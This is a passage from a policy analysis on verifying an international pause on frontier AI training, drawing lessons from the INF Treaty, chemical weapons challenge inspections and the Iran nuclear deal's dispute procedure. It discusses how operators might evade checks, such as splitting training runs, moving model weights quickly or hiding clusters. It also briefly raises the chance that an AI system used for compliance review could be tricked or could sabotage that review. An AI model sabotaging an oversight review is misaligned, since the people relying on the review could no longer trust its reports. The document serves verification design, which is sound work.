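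The display could not have settled the matter. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, which depends on its fuel capacity, weight and altitude. Nobody can determine these by looking at a closed tube. Ryabkov's figure had a similar weakness, since a cruise missile can always come down before its fuel runs out.

The United States gave notice of withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later. The White House cited nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings.

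Better evidence about the range appeared in October 2025, when Ukraine said Russia had fired the 9M729 at it 23 times since August. One missile flew more than 1,200 kilometers, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). Fragments from that strike carried the marking 9M729. Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Says Russia Fired Treaty-Breaking Missile 23 Times* noted that analysts called the fragments consistent with the missile but not definitive. If the reported distance is right, the claim that the missile could not exceed 500 kilometers looks very weak, although a flight in 2025 cannot prove what Russia tested in 2010.

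### Would fuller evidence have saved the treaty?

Podvig and Woolf think the handling of the evidence did damage. Over Krasnoyarsk, the two sides disagreed about the law but were looking at the same building, whereas they never agreed on the facts about the 9M729. The Obama administration apparently also wanted Russia to admit a violation, even an inadvertent one, before working out a remedy. That was a lot to ask, since Russia said it did not know exactly what it was accused of doing.

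Still, this is easy to overstate. Russia had wanted out of the treaty for years. Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, recalled his Russian counterpart telling him so in 2007. President Trump cited China's missiles as well as Russia's when he announced the withdrawal. Full disclosure might have exposed an American source and produced another denial.

Two governments that want to keep a treaty can settle a suspected breach with little rigor. In 2007 Russia tested an existing missile, the Topol-M, with several warheads, which the START treaty forbade. Russia declared it a new type, the RS-24. The two missiles looked essentially identical, so the treaty's commission agreed to distinguish them by a red-painted box on the RS-24's container. Washington apparently chose not to press the issue, and neither side had to prove its case.

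### Burden, certainty and silence

The INF Treaty had no rules for weighing evidence, so each side applied its own. Russia held that the accuser must prove its case. The United States decided for itself that Russia was in breach, then expected Russia to prove that it had returned to compliance. A forum for an AI pause would probably do better to divide the burden of proof. The complaining side would show reasonable grounds for suspicion, and the accused side would then have to account for the suspected cluster, because only the accused has the logs. A government could use weak complaints to extract information about its rival's industry, so each complaint would have to name a site, a period and a suspected activity.

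How sure a forum must be is harder to decide. In July 2018 NATO called a Russian violation "the most plausible assessment", and by December its foreign ministers strongly supported the American finding of a material breach. These are very different levels of confidence, and a little probability shows why the gap matters. Suppose a government is 90 percent confident that its rival is complying, so that the odds of a breach are 1 to 9. New evidence changes the odds as follows:

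new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence would be if there had been a breach than if there had not. With the invented payoffs used earlier for a government deciding whether to stay in a pause, leaving becomes the better choice once the chance of a breach passes one-third, and evidence with a ratio of 4.5 is enough to reach that point. If the forum requires 90 percent certainty for a finding, the ratio has to be 81. In the wide range between those ratios, the complaining side already wants to resume training, but the forum cannot yet rule in its favor. Lowering the standard for a finding would produce more false findings. A forum could instead set a low standard for demanding an answer, a higher one for demanding access, and the highest for a finding.

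Whether silence should count against the accused depends on why an innocent party might stay silent. The 2019 American compliance report treated Russia's secrecy and its failure to explain the tests as "important context" for the violation, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*. In an AI case, a state that has kept to the pause may still refuse to open its logs because they contain a company's most valuable secrets. If a violator would refuse nine times in ten and an innocent state three times in ten, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises a 10 percent chance of a breach to 25 percent. A refusal would be stronger evidence if the method of checking exposed no secrets, because innocent states would have less reason to refuse. If they refused only one time in ten, the same refusal would raise the chance to 50 percent.

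The forum could also act on a party's silence without inferring guilt from it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation. The forum could then rule on a refusal it had witnessed itself, and the complaining side would not have to reveal a source to prove it.

Russia's proposed exchange of demonstrations shows why hearing complaints and counter-complaints together is attractive, since each government gets something it can show at home. The danger is that an accused state can make its cooperation depend on a second dispute that may never end. During the Krasnoyarsk affair, the Soviets complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain. Podvig and Woolf think the complaint had merit, but it never canceled out the charge against the Soviets. An AI forum could give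 each complaint its own timetable and still let the parties settle several at once.

### What a complaint about AI training could rest on

The evidence that is safest to show is also the least conclusive. Satellite heat readings or estimates of a site's power use would reveal little that a rival did not already assume about the agency that collected them, but they cannot distinguish training from serving customers. Chip records are somewhat more conclusive. If sales and shipping documents put 100,000 chips at a site whose owner has declared 60,000, the owner has a discrepancy to explain. But a record obtained from a bank or supplier may reveal who copied it.

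An insider could say what the chips were doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 ways to check limits on research and lists whistleblowers first among those for finding covert projects. It suggests anonymous channels, asylum that extends to the informant's family, and rewards modeled on an American program for reporting securities fraud. That program pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It is unclear how well this would work against a government. Baker and colleagues note that it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

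Stolen files, such as training code or an internal log, might be the most persuasive evidence. But producing them would amount to admitting a break-in and would show the accused side which computers to secure. The accused side could also call the files forgeries, and the complaining side could hardly rebut that without explaining how it got them.

A company that trains one model in twelve batches is a close parallel to the 9M729 missile. Each batch looks lawful until someone shows that all twelve trained the same model. Satellites cannot detect that. Someone would have to compare the model at the end of one batch with the model at the start of the next, and a rival could probably get that comparison only from an insider or an intrusion.

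If the pause also restricted research, even the heat readings would often be useless. Scher cites an earlier analysis of the innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that about half of those innovations had required the equivalent of fewer than eight leading chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

### What the accused side could show

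An innocent state would have to prove that its account of the cluster's work was both true and complete. Baker and colleagues divide the problem in much this way, and different checks address each part.

To test whether the account is true, the operator would keep a log of every job, including the code, the data and the version of the model. Inspectors would pick random segments of the log and rerun them on a small separate cluster that both sides had physically secured. Matching results would show that the log was accurate for those segments. The model's weights, the adjustable numbers that make up a trained model, would enter the secured cluster, but only the word "match" or "mismatch" would need to leave it. If a tenth of the segments were false and every false one failed its rerun, 22 random checks would catch at least one about 90 percent of the time, since 0.9^22 is roughly 0.1.

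Reruns cannot reveal a job that the operator left out of the log. To find one, inspectors could measure the cluster's electricity use, estimate how much computing it did, and subtract the declared jobs. In the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, an error of 10 percent in that estimate would be enough to hide the 290-day forbidden run. With an error of 5 percent, the operator would have to spread the run over about 580 days to hide it. Devices on the cables between chips could also compare the traffic with the declared work.

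None of this is ready to settle a dispute between hostile governments. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them, and that a determined state could probably get around the checks on chips and power until research advances. An honest operator might fail a rerun because the same request can produce slightly different outputs each time, while a dishonest one might design code and data to pass. Nobody yet has a reliable way to calculate how much power a workload should draw. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers published in late November, likewise describes methods of varying maturity that need more research and testing.

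Supervised access needs less new equipment. Scher proposes that an AI system read a company's code and experiment logs and report only findings that bear on compliance, such as the presence of a forbidden training method. Human inspectors would never see the rest, but they would still have to confirm that the system had reviewed the right code, that nobody had tricked it, and that it was not sabotaging the review. Inspectors could also interview engineers with an official from the engineers' own country present, though the official's presence might keep engineers from talking.

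If a pause began now, the forum would probably have to rely mainly on records, interviews and informants. Meters and reruns could provide supporting evidence, but an accused government would have plausible grounds for disputing any unfavorable result from them.

### A shared staff or each side's own intelligence

Under the American treaties with Moscow, each government analyzed the evidence itself and reached its own conclusion. This protects secrets well because an agency need not show anyone its sources, but it does little to persuade others. In the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile, the United States partly overcame this problem by sharing evidence with allies, and in November 2018 the Netherlands said it had independently confirmed the violation. That helped unite NATO but did not change Russia's position.

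Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that an international organization equipped to keep secrets can ease the accuser's problem. A government gives sensitive intelligence to the organization, which analyzes it and acts on it without revealing the source. In the best case, the organization's staff use the intelligence to find their own evidence, which they can show openly. Acton (2014) accepts in *International Verification and Intelligence* that such sharing carries risks for both the intelligence agencies and the organization, but considers it critical to effective verification.

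Proving a breach without exposing how it was found is much harder with only two parties. If half the commission's technical staff were Chinese, giving them a tip about a Chinese laboratory would be close to giving it to the laboratory. Staff from third countries would help if both powers trusted them. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would use a technical body staffed from certain signatory countries.

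A complaining side could also reveal less by asking the staff to check one cluster's logs for one week in March without saying why. The request itself is a clue, but the staff could hide it among routine checks. If they examined twenty clusters every month, most chosen at random, and each government could secretly add one to the list, the accused side would not know which check had come from a tip.

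The best argument for a shared staff is that it could operate the power meters and rerun logged computations. Both governments would have agreed to these methods in advance and would receive the same results, so neither would have a source to protect. This works only for declared clusters, because an undeclared one would have neither the meters nor the logs. The case against an undeclared cluster would have to start with one side's own intelligence, which the shared staff could probably confirm only by entering the building.

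## Inspection on demand: the chemical weapons challenge procedure

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can have international inspectors enter any building, declared or not, on another member's territory, and the host may not refuse. Neither side had this right in the disputes over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, and 193 states had joined by 2021. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements it. A Director-General runs the staff of inspectors, and an Executive Council of 41 member governments supervises the work. Most inspections are routine visits to sites that governments have declared. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another member's request. *Controlling Chemical Weapons in the New International Order* (Caves and Carus,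 2022) reports that no member had requested one as of August 2022. The only evidence of how one would work therefore comes from the treaty's text and from rehearsals.

### Ten days to explain

A suspicious government can start by asking for an explanation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the accused government has 10 days to answer and must explain how its answer settles the matter. The suspicious government can also ask through the Executive Council, which has 24 hours to forward the question and another 24 hours to pass back the reply. The accused government still has 10 days to answer, so this route can take 12 days.

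If the reply is inadequate, the complaining side can demand a fuller one, and the Council may have the Director-General assemble experts to examine the evidence and write a factual report. The complaining side can then ask for a special session of the Council. If its doubts remain 60 days after its original request, or if it thinks the matter is urgent, it can ask for a special session of the whole membership. Either body may recommend a remedy.

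A state can meet a deadline for answering questions without giving useful answers. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent in 2020, 45 members jointly questioned Russia under Article IX. Caves and Carus describe Russia's answers as nonresponsive.

Members disagree about whether a government has to ask questions before it demands an inspection. Many developing countries treat the inspection as a last resort, while developed countries say there is no duty to ask first. Asada (2006), in *The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, thinks the Convention's text favors the developed countries. The text says that members "should" try to clear up doubts first, "without prejudice" to their right to request an inspection. Experts at a 2002 workshop, recorded in Tucker (2002), *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical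 Weapons Convention*, thought that many countries would take an unannounced challenge as an insult, but that asking first could give a violator time to remove the evidence.

### Thirty-one votes to stop an inspection

A challenge request must specify the country, the team's point of entry, the size and type of the site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. The complaining side can hold back the exact location until shortly before the team arrives. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour, checks that it is complete and starts preparing a team.

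Once it receives the request, the Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. Three-quarters of all its members must judge the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope, and neither the complaining side nor the accused side may take part. In a stop vote like this, the inspection goes ahead unless enough members object. The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If both disputing states sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them vote against stopping it, abstain or fail to turn up. That could easily happen. Tucker notes that many representatives were based in Brussels and might not reach The Hague or get instructions from home in time.

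The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, has the opposite rule. An on-site inspection needs yes votes from at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council, so 22 members can prevent one by voting no, abstaining or staying away.

An approval vote is good at stopping frivolous requests, because a government that only wants to harass a rival will struggle to find 30 supporters. But it can also block sound requests, because the complaining side has to persuade 30 governments, which may mean showing them intelligence, while the accused side only needs enough members to do nothing. Under a stop vote, doing nothing helps the complaining side. Asada adds that members would then argue about whether the request was abusive rather than whether to approve it. However, a stop vote would also let most abusive requests through. The Convention deals with those afterward,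 when the Council reviews whether the complaining side abused its right and, if so, whether it should bear some of the cost.

A 2016 vote shows how much abstentions can matter. The Council decided to inspect certain sites in Syria by 28 votes to four, with nine abstentions. If approval had required the same share of votes as under the test-ban treaty, the proposal would have needed 25 of the 41 votes. It would have passed, but not if four of its supporters had abstained. If this had been a challenge request, opponents would have needed 31 votes to stop it.

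Neither a vote to approve inspections nor a vote to stop them would be much use in a commission made up only of the United States and China. If the disputing sides cannot vote, nobody is left to decide. If they can, requiring both to approve an inspection gives the accused side a veto, and requiring both to stop one lets every request through. A two-party AI forum would have to choose one of these results or bring in members from other countries. If it let every request through, it could discourage harassment by limiting each side to a few inspections a year, a quota the Chemical Weapons Convention does not have.

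### From the airport to the door

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable for the visit. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. No citizen of either disputing state may serve on the team, but the complaining side may propose an observer. If the host refuses the observer, the final report records the refusal.

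Within 24 hours of the team's landing, the host must accept the perimeter that the complaining side has drawn around the site or propose another that contains all of it. The workshop experts thought a host might want a larger one to keep inspectors away from sensitive buildings for a while or to have more places to hide things. The team must be at the perimeter within 36 hours of landing. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after that, the host's perimeter stands. The host must also let the inspectors in by then, at most 108 hours after they land. With the 12 hours' notice, a host can have 120 hours, or five days, to prepare.

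Within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. Tucker reports that the OPCW considered this worthless, since a guilty host would be monitoring itself. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they keep their own log and photographs of the exits, and they can take air and soil samples in a band up to 50 meters wide around the outside. They can search departing vehicles other than private cars, within limits that protect the host's secrets, but they cannot search people. During a trial inspection at a chemical plant, a shift change sent dozens of vehicles out at once, and the inspectors could check only the large trucks and tankers.

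Five days may be tolerable because chemical weapons leave traces that are hard to remove. Asada cites the arms control expert Michael Krepon, who wrote that modern equipment could find traces of a chemical agent in the vessels where it was made, even after extensive cleaning. Investigators found traces of sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village in northern Iraq more than four years after Iraqi aircraft had bombed it.

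Once inside, the inspectors have 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more. They must send the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their headquarters. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection so that it can identify confidential material, and the final version is due within 30 days.

Access to a declared chemical site is much faster. If the requested perimeter falls within the declared one, the host must bring the team there within 24 hours of landing, and the briefing before entry may last at most three hours.

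| Stage | Undeclared site | Declared chemical site |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice before landing | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Landing to entry, at most | 108 hours | 27 hours |
| Visit, at most | 84 hours | 84 hours |
| Return to first report, at most | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Total | 276 hours (11.5 days) | 195 hours (about 8 days) |

These totals exclude travel, which has no fixed time limit. The OPCW has no aircraft and found charter flights too expensive, so a large team might have to wait for seats on commercial flights. If the complaining side first sought an explanation through the Council, that could add 12 days, bringing the total for an undeclared site to 23.5 days, excluding travel.

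### What the host may cover up

Inspectors and the host negotiate over what the inspectors may see inside the site. The Convention calls this managed access. It lets inspectors check a suspicion while the host shields unrelated secrets. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It may have the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings to inspect instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

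In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has withheld is unrelated to the suspected breach. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

British officials practiced challenge inspections at government sites. John Walker of the Foreign Office told a 2002 workshop that inspectors could be given some form of access to any building, however sensitive. He also warned hosts against being too helpful, because inspectors then suspected that the host was steering them. In one British exercise, the person playing the observer had a list of secrets to collect, so the host confined him to a small room. The observer then called a press conference and accused the host of hiding essential information.

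Domestic law can also restrict or delay inspections. The Convention requires the greatest degree of access, taking into account any constitutional limits on searches. In the United States, if an owner refuses entry, the government needs a criminal warrant, and a site with three unwilling owners requires three warrants. That could be a common problem at data centers, where one company may own the building, another the chips and a third the model. A 1998 American law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Asada writes that such a refusal would breach the Convention.

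### Why nobody has asked

Mathews's *The First Review Conference of the CWC* reports that in 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections a year. Suspicions of breaches have been common since then. In 2003 the United States told the other members that it believed Iran had stockpiled several kinds of chemical agent, but it did not request an inspection. Some governments considered requesting one after the Navalny poisoning.

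Fear that an inspection will find nothing is probably the best explanation. Inspectors may go to the wrong building or arrive after the evidence has gone, and the public may then conclude that the accused side is innocent. Suppose a government is 60 percent sure of a breach, and an inspection would find proof in half of all real breaches and never in an innocent site. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance of a breach falls only to 43 percent (0.3 / 0.7). Under the invented payoffs used earlier for an AI pause, the government would still do better to leave the pause, but leaving would be much harder to justify. Asada suspects that the United States reasons this way, because during the negotiations it strongly opposed letting the OPCW's governing bodies determine whether a violation had occurred.

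Governments also worry about exposing intelligence. The Convention requires the state requesting an inspection to provide "all appropriate information" behind its concern, but it sets no standard of proof, and the workshop experts thought sources could stay secret. But inspectors need precise information to know where to look, so a request kept vague to protect a source makes them more likely to find no violation.

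An accused state might retaliate by requesting an inspection of its accuser. When the United States accused Iran of violations in 2003, Iran accused it in return. Greengarden (2019), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that several countries could make the original request jointly and that the Council would probably block a baseless counter-request. This seems too optimistic, since blocking a baseless request takes as many votes as blocking a sound one. Under an AI pause, retaliation would be very likely because each side would have large computing clusters that the other wanted to inspect. Retaliation might do little harm if both sides were complying and managed access worked.

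Requesting a challenge inspection has become politically harder over time, because the first request would now be a major event. Caves and Carus also warn that a state might leave the Convention if an inspection fully exposed its violations.

Finally, governments have had easier options than a challenge inspection. Mathews notes that several resolved their concerns by asking for clarification. For Syria, they created special investigations outside the Convention's procedures, some to determine who was responsible for attacks (Bertha 2021, *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*). These alternatives help explain why nobody challenged Syria, but not why nobody challenged Russia after it failed to answer the questions about Navalny.

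Only a member government can request a challenge inspection, so criticism of the failure to use such inspections should fall mainly on the members. Nathan Busch and Joseph Pilat instead fault the OPCW, according to a book review from NDU Press (2018).

### The case for inspecting Syria in 2018

On 7 April 2018 a Syrian government helicopter dropped a chlorine bomb on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. They aimed 76 of them at the Barzah research center near Damascus. Greengarden argues that the United States should have requested a challenge inspection instead, since it knew enough about the buildings to target them and could therefore have drawn an inspection perimeter around them.

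OPCW inspectors had already visited Barzah twice in 2017 under a special Council decision and reported no sign of a violation, but Greengarden argues that those visits were weak tests. The OPCW told Syria on 19 January 2017 that inspectors would come on 29 January. Syria delayed the visit on security grounds until late February, and the inspectors did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have cut the warning to five days, plus any travel time after notice, and could have included an American observer.

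An inspection might still have proved little. Chlorine has many lawful uses, including in pharmaceuticals, which Syrian scientists said was Barzah's business. Finding some there would not have shown whether it was meant for weapons, much as finding busy chips in a data center would not show whether they were doing banned work. Syria could also have refused to let the team in, as Greengarden concedes. Investigators sent to Douma after the attack could not enter the town until almost a week after they arrived in Syria, because of security problems.

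The three governments fired the missiles to punish the use of chemical weapons and discourage more of it, whereas a challenge inspection only establishes facts. If the United States had requested an inspection on 8 April, the first report could have arrived around 20 April, or later allowing for travel. Greengarden makes a good case for requesting an inspection, but a weaker one that it could have replaced the strikes. A request months earlier, when the doubts about Barzah were already known, would have been more useful.

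### Can an unused right still deter?

Governments have often said that they suspected a breach and then not requested a challenge inspection, and a would-be violator can see that. The lack of requests does not by itself prove that the procedure has failed, because nobody would need to request an inspection if the procedure deterred every violation.

Suppose a violator stands to gain g from cheating and lose L if caught. Let r be the chance that somebody requests an inspection and d the chance that it finds proof. The threat of inspection deters the violator when

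r × d × L > g

If a violator would lose ten times as much from being caught as it would gain from cheating, and an inspection would find proof half the time, the chance that another state requests an inspection (r) has to exceed 20 percent to deter cheating. After more than two decades without a request, a violator would probably estimate r to be much lower.

Britain has argued that inspections deter best when they happen "reasonably frequently", and most of the workshop's discussion supported this view. India objected that nobody should treat entering another's house as a casual, repetitive activity. Both have a point, because inspections would be less insulting if they were frequent, but governments will not agree to that while each one is an accusation.

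One solution is to let any member request an inspection without alleging a breach. Britain proposed this for chemical inspections in 1989, but developing countries rejected it because it looked too much like a challenge inspection and would have added to the burden on their industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency adopted something similar for nuclear sites in 1997. In Europe, a 1986 agreement on military activities let a state request an inspection if it doubted another's compliance and gave its reasons. The parties had dropped both conditions by 1994, and Asada thinks this was probably because the requests had become routine.

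The two sides in an AI pause could begin with the approach the Europeans eventually reached. Each side could make, say, six short-notice visits a year without giving a reason, and would be expected to use them all. This would hide which visits were based on secret intelligence, as random log checks would. It would also avoid the problem of who makes the first challenge, since both sides would have made several before any serious dispute arose.

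### A challenge inspection of a data center

The chemical timetable would give an AI violator far too much warning. An operator can stop a training run within minutes, save its progress and use the same chips to serve customers. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can send elsewhere in about 27 minutes. Someone could also carry it out on a pocket-sized drive, and chemical inspectors could not search people's pockets. If the operator has encrypted its files, destroying the key makes them unreadable almost at once, and training leaves no trace comparable to the residue in a reaction vessel.

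Inspectors would therefore need to preserve the evidence when the operator received notice, before they reached the site. The most important items would be records of which jobs ran on which chips, saved copies of models, and logs of data leaving the building. The operator would also have to keep every chip and drive on site. It should not have to shut down the whole cluster. That would do more damage than copying the records, because it could cost an innocent company a lot of money and give its rivals a reason to make false complaints.

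The operator could not be trusted to make those copies, for the same reason the OPCW distrusts a host's record of its own traffic. Equipment that both sides had installed and sealed beforehand would have to make them, perhaps by continuously storing the job records where the operator could not alter them. Like power meters and reruns, this would work only at declared clusters.

At an undeclared cluster, the best evidence would probably be the chips themselves. If each rack held 72 chips, a cluster of 100,000 would fill nearly 1,400 racks. Clearing them out in five days would mean removing one about every five minutes, and satellites or inspectors at the gate would have a good chance of detecting the trucks. The agreement could make any large undeclared cluster a breach, whatever its chips were doing. Inspectors would then only have to count hardware, which is much easier than reconstructing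 a deleted training run. A smaller cluster would be easier to move or hide.

Managed access would need different rules too. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host cover its computers and log them off, which is reasonable at a chemical plant but would defeat an inspection of a data center. The host would still need to shield the model's weights, the training data and code, customers' requests, and perhaps the way the chips are connected. Inspectors would need to know the number and type of chips, see the job records, and have jobs rerun to check those records. As with chemical samples, the host could restrict what the results revealed, here to whether the records were accurate and whether a job had exceeded the agreed limit.

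Choosing halls at random would also limit what inspectors saw. Suppose a cluster has 50 halls and five have been used for forbidden training. Inspectors who examined the preserved records for ten halls chosen at random would have about a 69 percent chance of including at least one of the five. A host that wanted to clear its name could let them examine the records for more halls.

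## Deadlines and automatic penalties: the Iran nuclear deal's Joint Commission

Chemical weapons inspectors work to a strict timetable, but after they report, a dispute can continue indefinitely, and no penalty follows unless governments agree on one. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to solve both problems. If a complaint against Iran was still unresolved after 35 days, the complaining government could take it to the UN Security Council. Thirty days later, the UN's old sanctions would return automatically, a step known as snapback, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany lodged a complaint in January 2020, and snapback followed in September 2025, so a procedure that could have taken 65 days took more than five and a half years.

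### Eight members and a lot of paperwork

Iran concluded the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Iran promised that for 15 years it would keep only a small stockpile of enriched uranium and enrich it to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. The other parties promised to lift their nuclear-related sanctions. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check that Iran complied. Six days later, the UN Security Council endorsed the deal in *Resolution 2231* (2015), which made snapback legally binding.

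The eight parties each had one seat and one vote on a Joint Commission, which the EU's foreign policy chief coordinated. The deal's *Annex IV*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out the commission's rules. The commission met every three months. Any member could also request a meeting, which had to take place within a week, or within three days if the matter was urgent. The commission's work was confidential, and it made nearly all its decisions by consensus, so any member, including Iran, could block them.

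Like the US–Soviet commission, the Joint Commission had duties besides hearing complaints. It reviewed the design of a rebuilt research reactor and Iran's plans for new types of centrifuge, the machines that enrich uranium. It also ran a purchasing channel. A country that wanted to sell Iran nuclear-related goods sent a proposal to a working group, whose members had 30 working days to object, and silence counted as consent. A single objection blocked the sale unless two members took the proposal to the full commission, which had to agree unanimously. Approved sales went to the Security Council and proceeded unless the Council rejected them within five working days.

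An AI commission could usefully copy this kind of advance approval. If a company had to get approval for a new cluster's design and purpose before switching it on, the two governments would have less to argue about later.

### Sixty-five days from complaint to sanctions

Paragraph 36 of the deal let Iran complain to the commission about a suspected breach by any other party, and let any other party complain about Iran. A party that was still dissatisfied after the commission's review could refer the complaint to the foreign ministers. Either side in the dispute could also request a non-binding opinion from an advisory board, alongside the ministers' review or instead of it. The board had three members, one chosen by each side and one independent. The commission then considered the board's opinion. If the complaining side still thought it faced "significant non-performance", it could stop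 keeping some or all of its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both.

| Days | Stage | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | The commission tries to resolve the issue | By consensus |
| 16–30 | Ministers, the advisory board or both consider it | By consensus for ministers; none for the board |
| 31–35 | The commission considers the board's opinion | None |
| 36–65 | The Security Council votes on keeping sanctions lifted | None, unless the Council decides otherwise |

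*A quick guide to the JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* (Hickey, 2020) points out that the complaining side could let the matter drop at the end of the first 35 days instead of notifying the Council, and the deal would continue.

Nobody in this procedure could make a finding. The commission and the ministers represented the same governments that were in dispute. Wolters Kluwer's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism that Could Lead to the Snap Back*, a lawyer's analysis, notes that only the advisory board offered even minimal neutrality. According to *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism* (Curtis and Lincy, 2020), the deal did not explain how to choose the board's independent member. An accused state could prevent an opinion by stalling over the choice, but the complaining side did not need one to go to the Council. The complaining side decided for itself whether it had received a satisfactory answer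 and whether the breach was significant.

### A vote to keep the sanctions lifted

The Security Council can normally impose sanctions only if nine of its 15 members vote in favor and none of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) votes against. Russia or China could therefore have protected Iran with a veto. During the negotiations, Samantha Power, the American ambassador to the UN, said that the United States wanted a snapback that would not need their support. *Explaining UN 'Snapback' in the Iran Deal*, published just after the deal by RUSI, a British defense institute, describes how the negotiators achieved this.

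They had the Council respond to a complaint by voting on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, rather than whether to restore them. Like any other resolution, one to keep them lifted needed nine votes and no veto. If Britain had complained, it could veto the resolution, and the sanctions would return even if the other 14 members wanted them to stay lifted. Iran's friends could not prevent this by avoiding a vote. If no member proposed a resolution within 10 days, the Council's president had to propose one, and if none passed within 30 days, the sanctions returned at midnight.

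This is a stop vote, but it favors the complaining side even more than the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which excludes both disputing states from voting. A permanent member of the Security Council that complained about Iran could veto the attempt to stop its own complaint.

The procedure was much less useful to Iran. If Iran complained that the United States had kept its sanctions in place, taking the complaint to the Council would lead to more sanctions on Iran. RUSI predicted that Iran would instead stop complying after the first 35 days. It also warned that this might leave the other members unable to use snapback, since only the original complainant could refer a dispute to the Council. To prevent this, it suggested that another member file a parallel complaint whenever Iran filed one.

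Using snapback also risked ending the deal it was meant to protect, because Iran had stated on record that it would treat any return of the sanctions as grounds to stop complying. The Europeans could therefore use the penalty only once, and only if they were prepared to lose the deal.

### Twenty-four days to reach a suspected site

The deal had a separate procedure for undeclared sites. If the IAEA suspected forbidden work at one, it first told Iran why and asked for an explanation. If the explanation did not satisfy the agency, it could request access in writing, and Iran could propose another way to settle the concern. If Iran and the agency could not agree within 14 days of the request, the Joint Commission had seven days to advise on what Iran must do, and Iran had three more days to do it.

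The commission could give this advice by a vote of five of its eight members, a rare exception to the consensus rule. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could reach five votes even if Iran, Russia and China objected. After the United States left, the four remaining Western members would have needed the vote of Russia, China or Iran to demand an inspection, because the rule still required five.

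The 24 days began only when the IAEA requested access, and the deal set no deadline for the questions that came before that request. If Iran still refused to let inspectors in after the 24 days, the remaining remedy was a complaint, which would take at least another 65 days, for a total of 89. In that time, a developer could complete three consecutive training runs on 100,000 chips.

A wait of 24 days is easier to accept for uranium, which leaves traces that last for years, than for computer records, which can disappear in minutes. In September 2026 the IAEA's board cited Iran for failing to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Western officials suspect the traces could be evidence of a secret weapons program that ended in 2003.

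### The United States leaves, and Iran stops complying

The United States withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. It did both without using the dispute procedure, and the remaining members had no way to penalize it. A year later, Iran began to abandon the deal's limits in stages. In the fifth and last stage, on 5 January 2020, it announced that it would no longer observe any limit on the number of its centrifuges.

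Iran said it was entitled to do this because it had already used the dispute procedure, citing President Hassan Rouhani's communications to European leaders and a series of ministerial meetings between May 2018 and May 2019. Britain, France and Germany replied that Iran had never used the formal channels, so it could not claim the remedy available at the end of that process. Curtis and Lincy think the text supports the Europeans, as does the Wolters Kluwer analysis. This reading of paragraph 36 is probably right. But Iran could also point to paragraph 26, which records its warning that it would treat renewed American sanctions as grounds to stop complying, and does not require Iran to complain to the commission first.

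Iran and the Europeans were still arguing about this in 2025, when Iran insisted in a letter that the history of the dispute procedure did not start on the date the Europeans gave. Paragraph 36 did not specify what form a complaint had to take. An AI pause agreement could easily fix this by having a secretariat register each complaint and confirm the date in writing to both governments.

The Europeans filed their own complaint on 14 January 2020. If nobody had extended the deadlines, UN sanctions could have returned around 19 March. But on 24 January the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, announced that discussions would continue beyond the first 15 days because the issues were complex. In February he reportedly said that he would "continuously postpone" the deadline, since the aim was to preserve the deal. Curtis and Lincy thought the Europeans also wanted to keep the complaint from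 reaching the Security Council, where the United States could use its veto to restore the sanctions.

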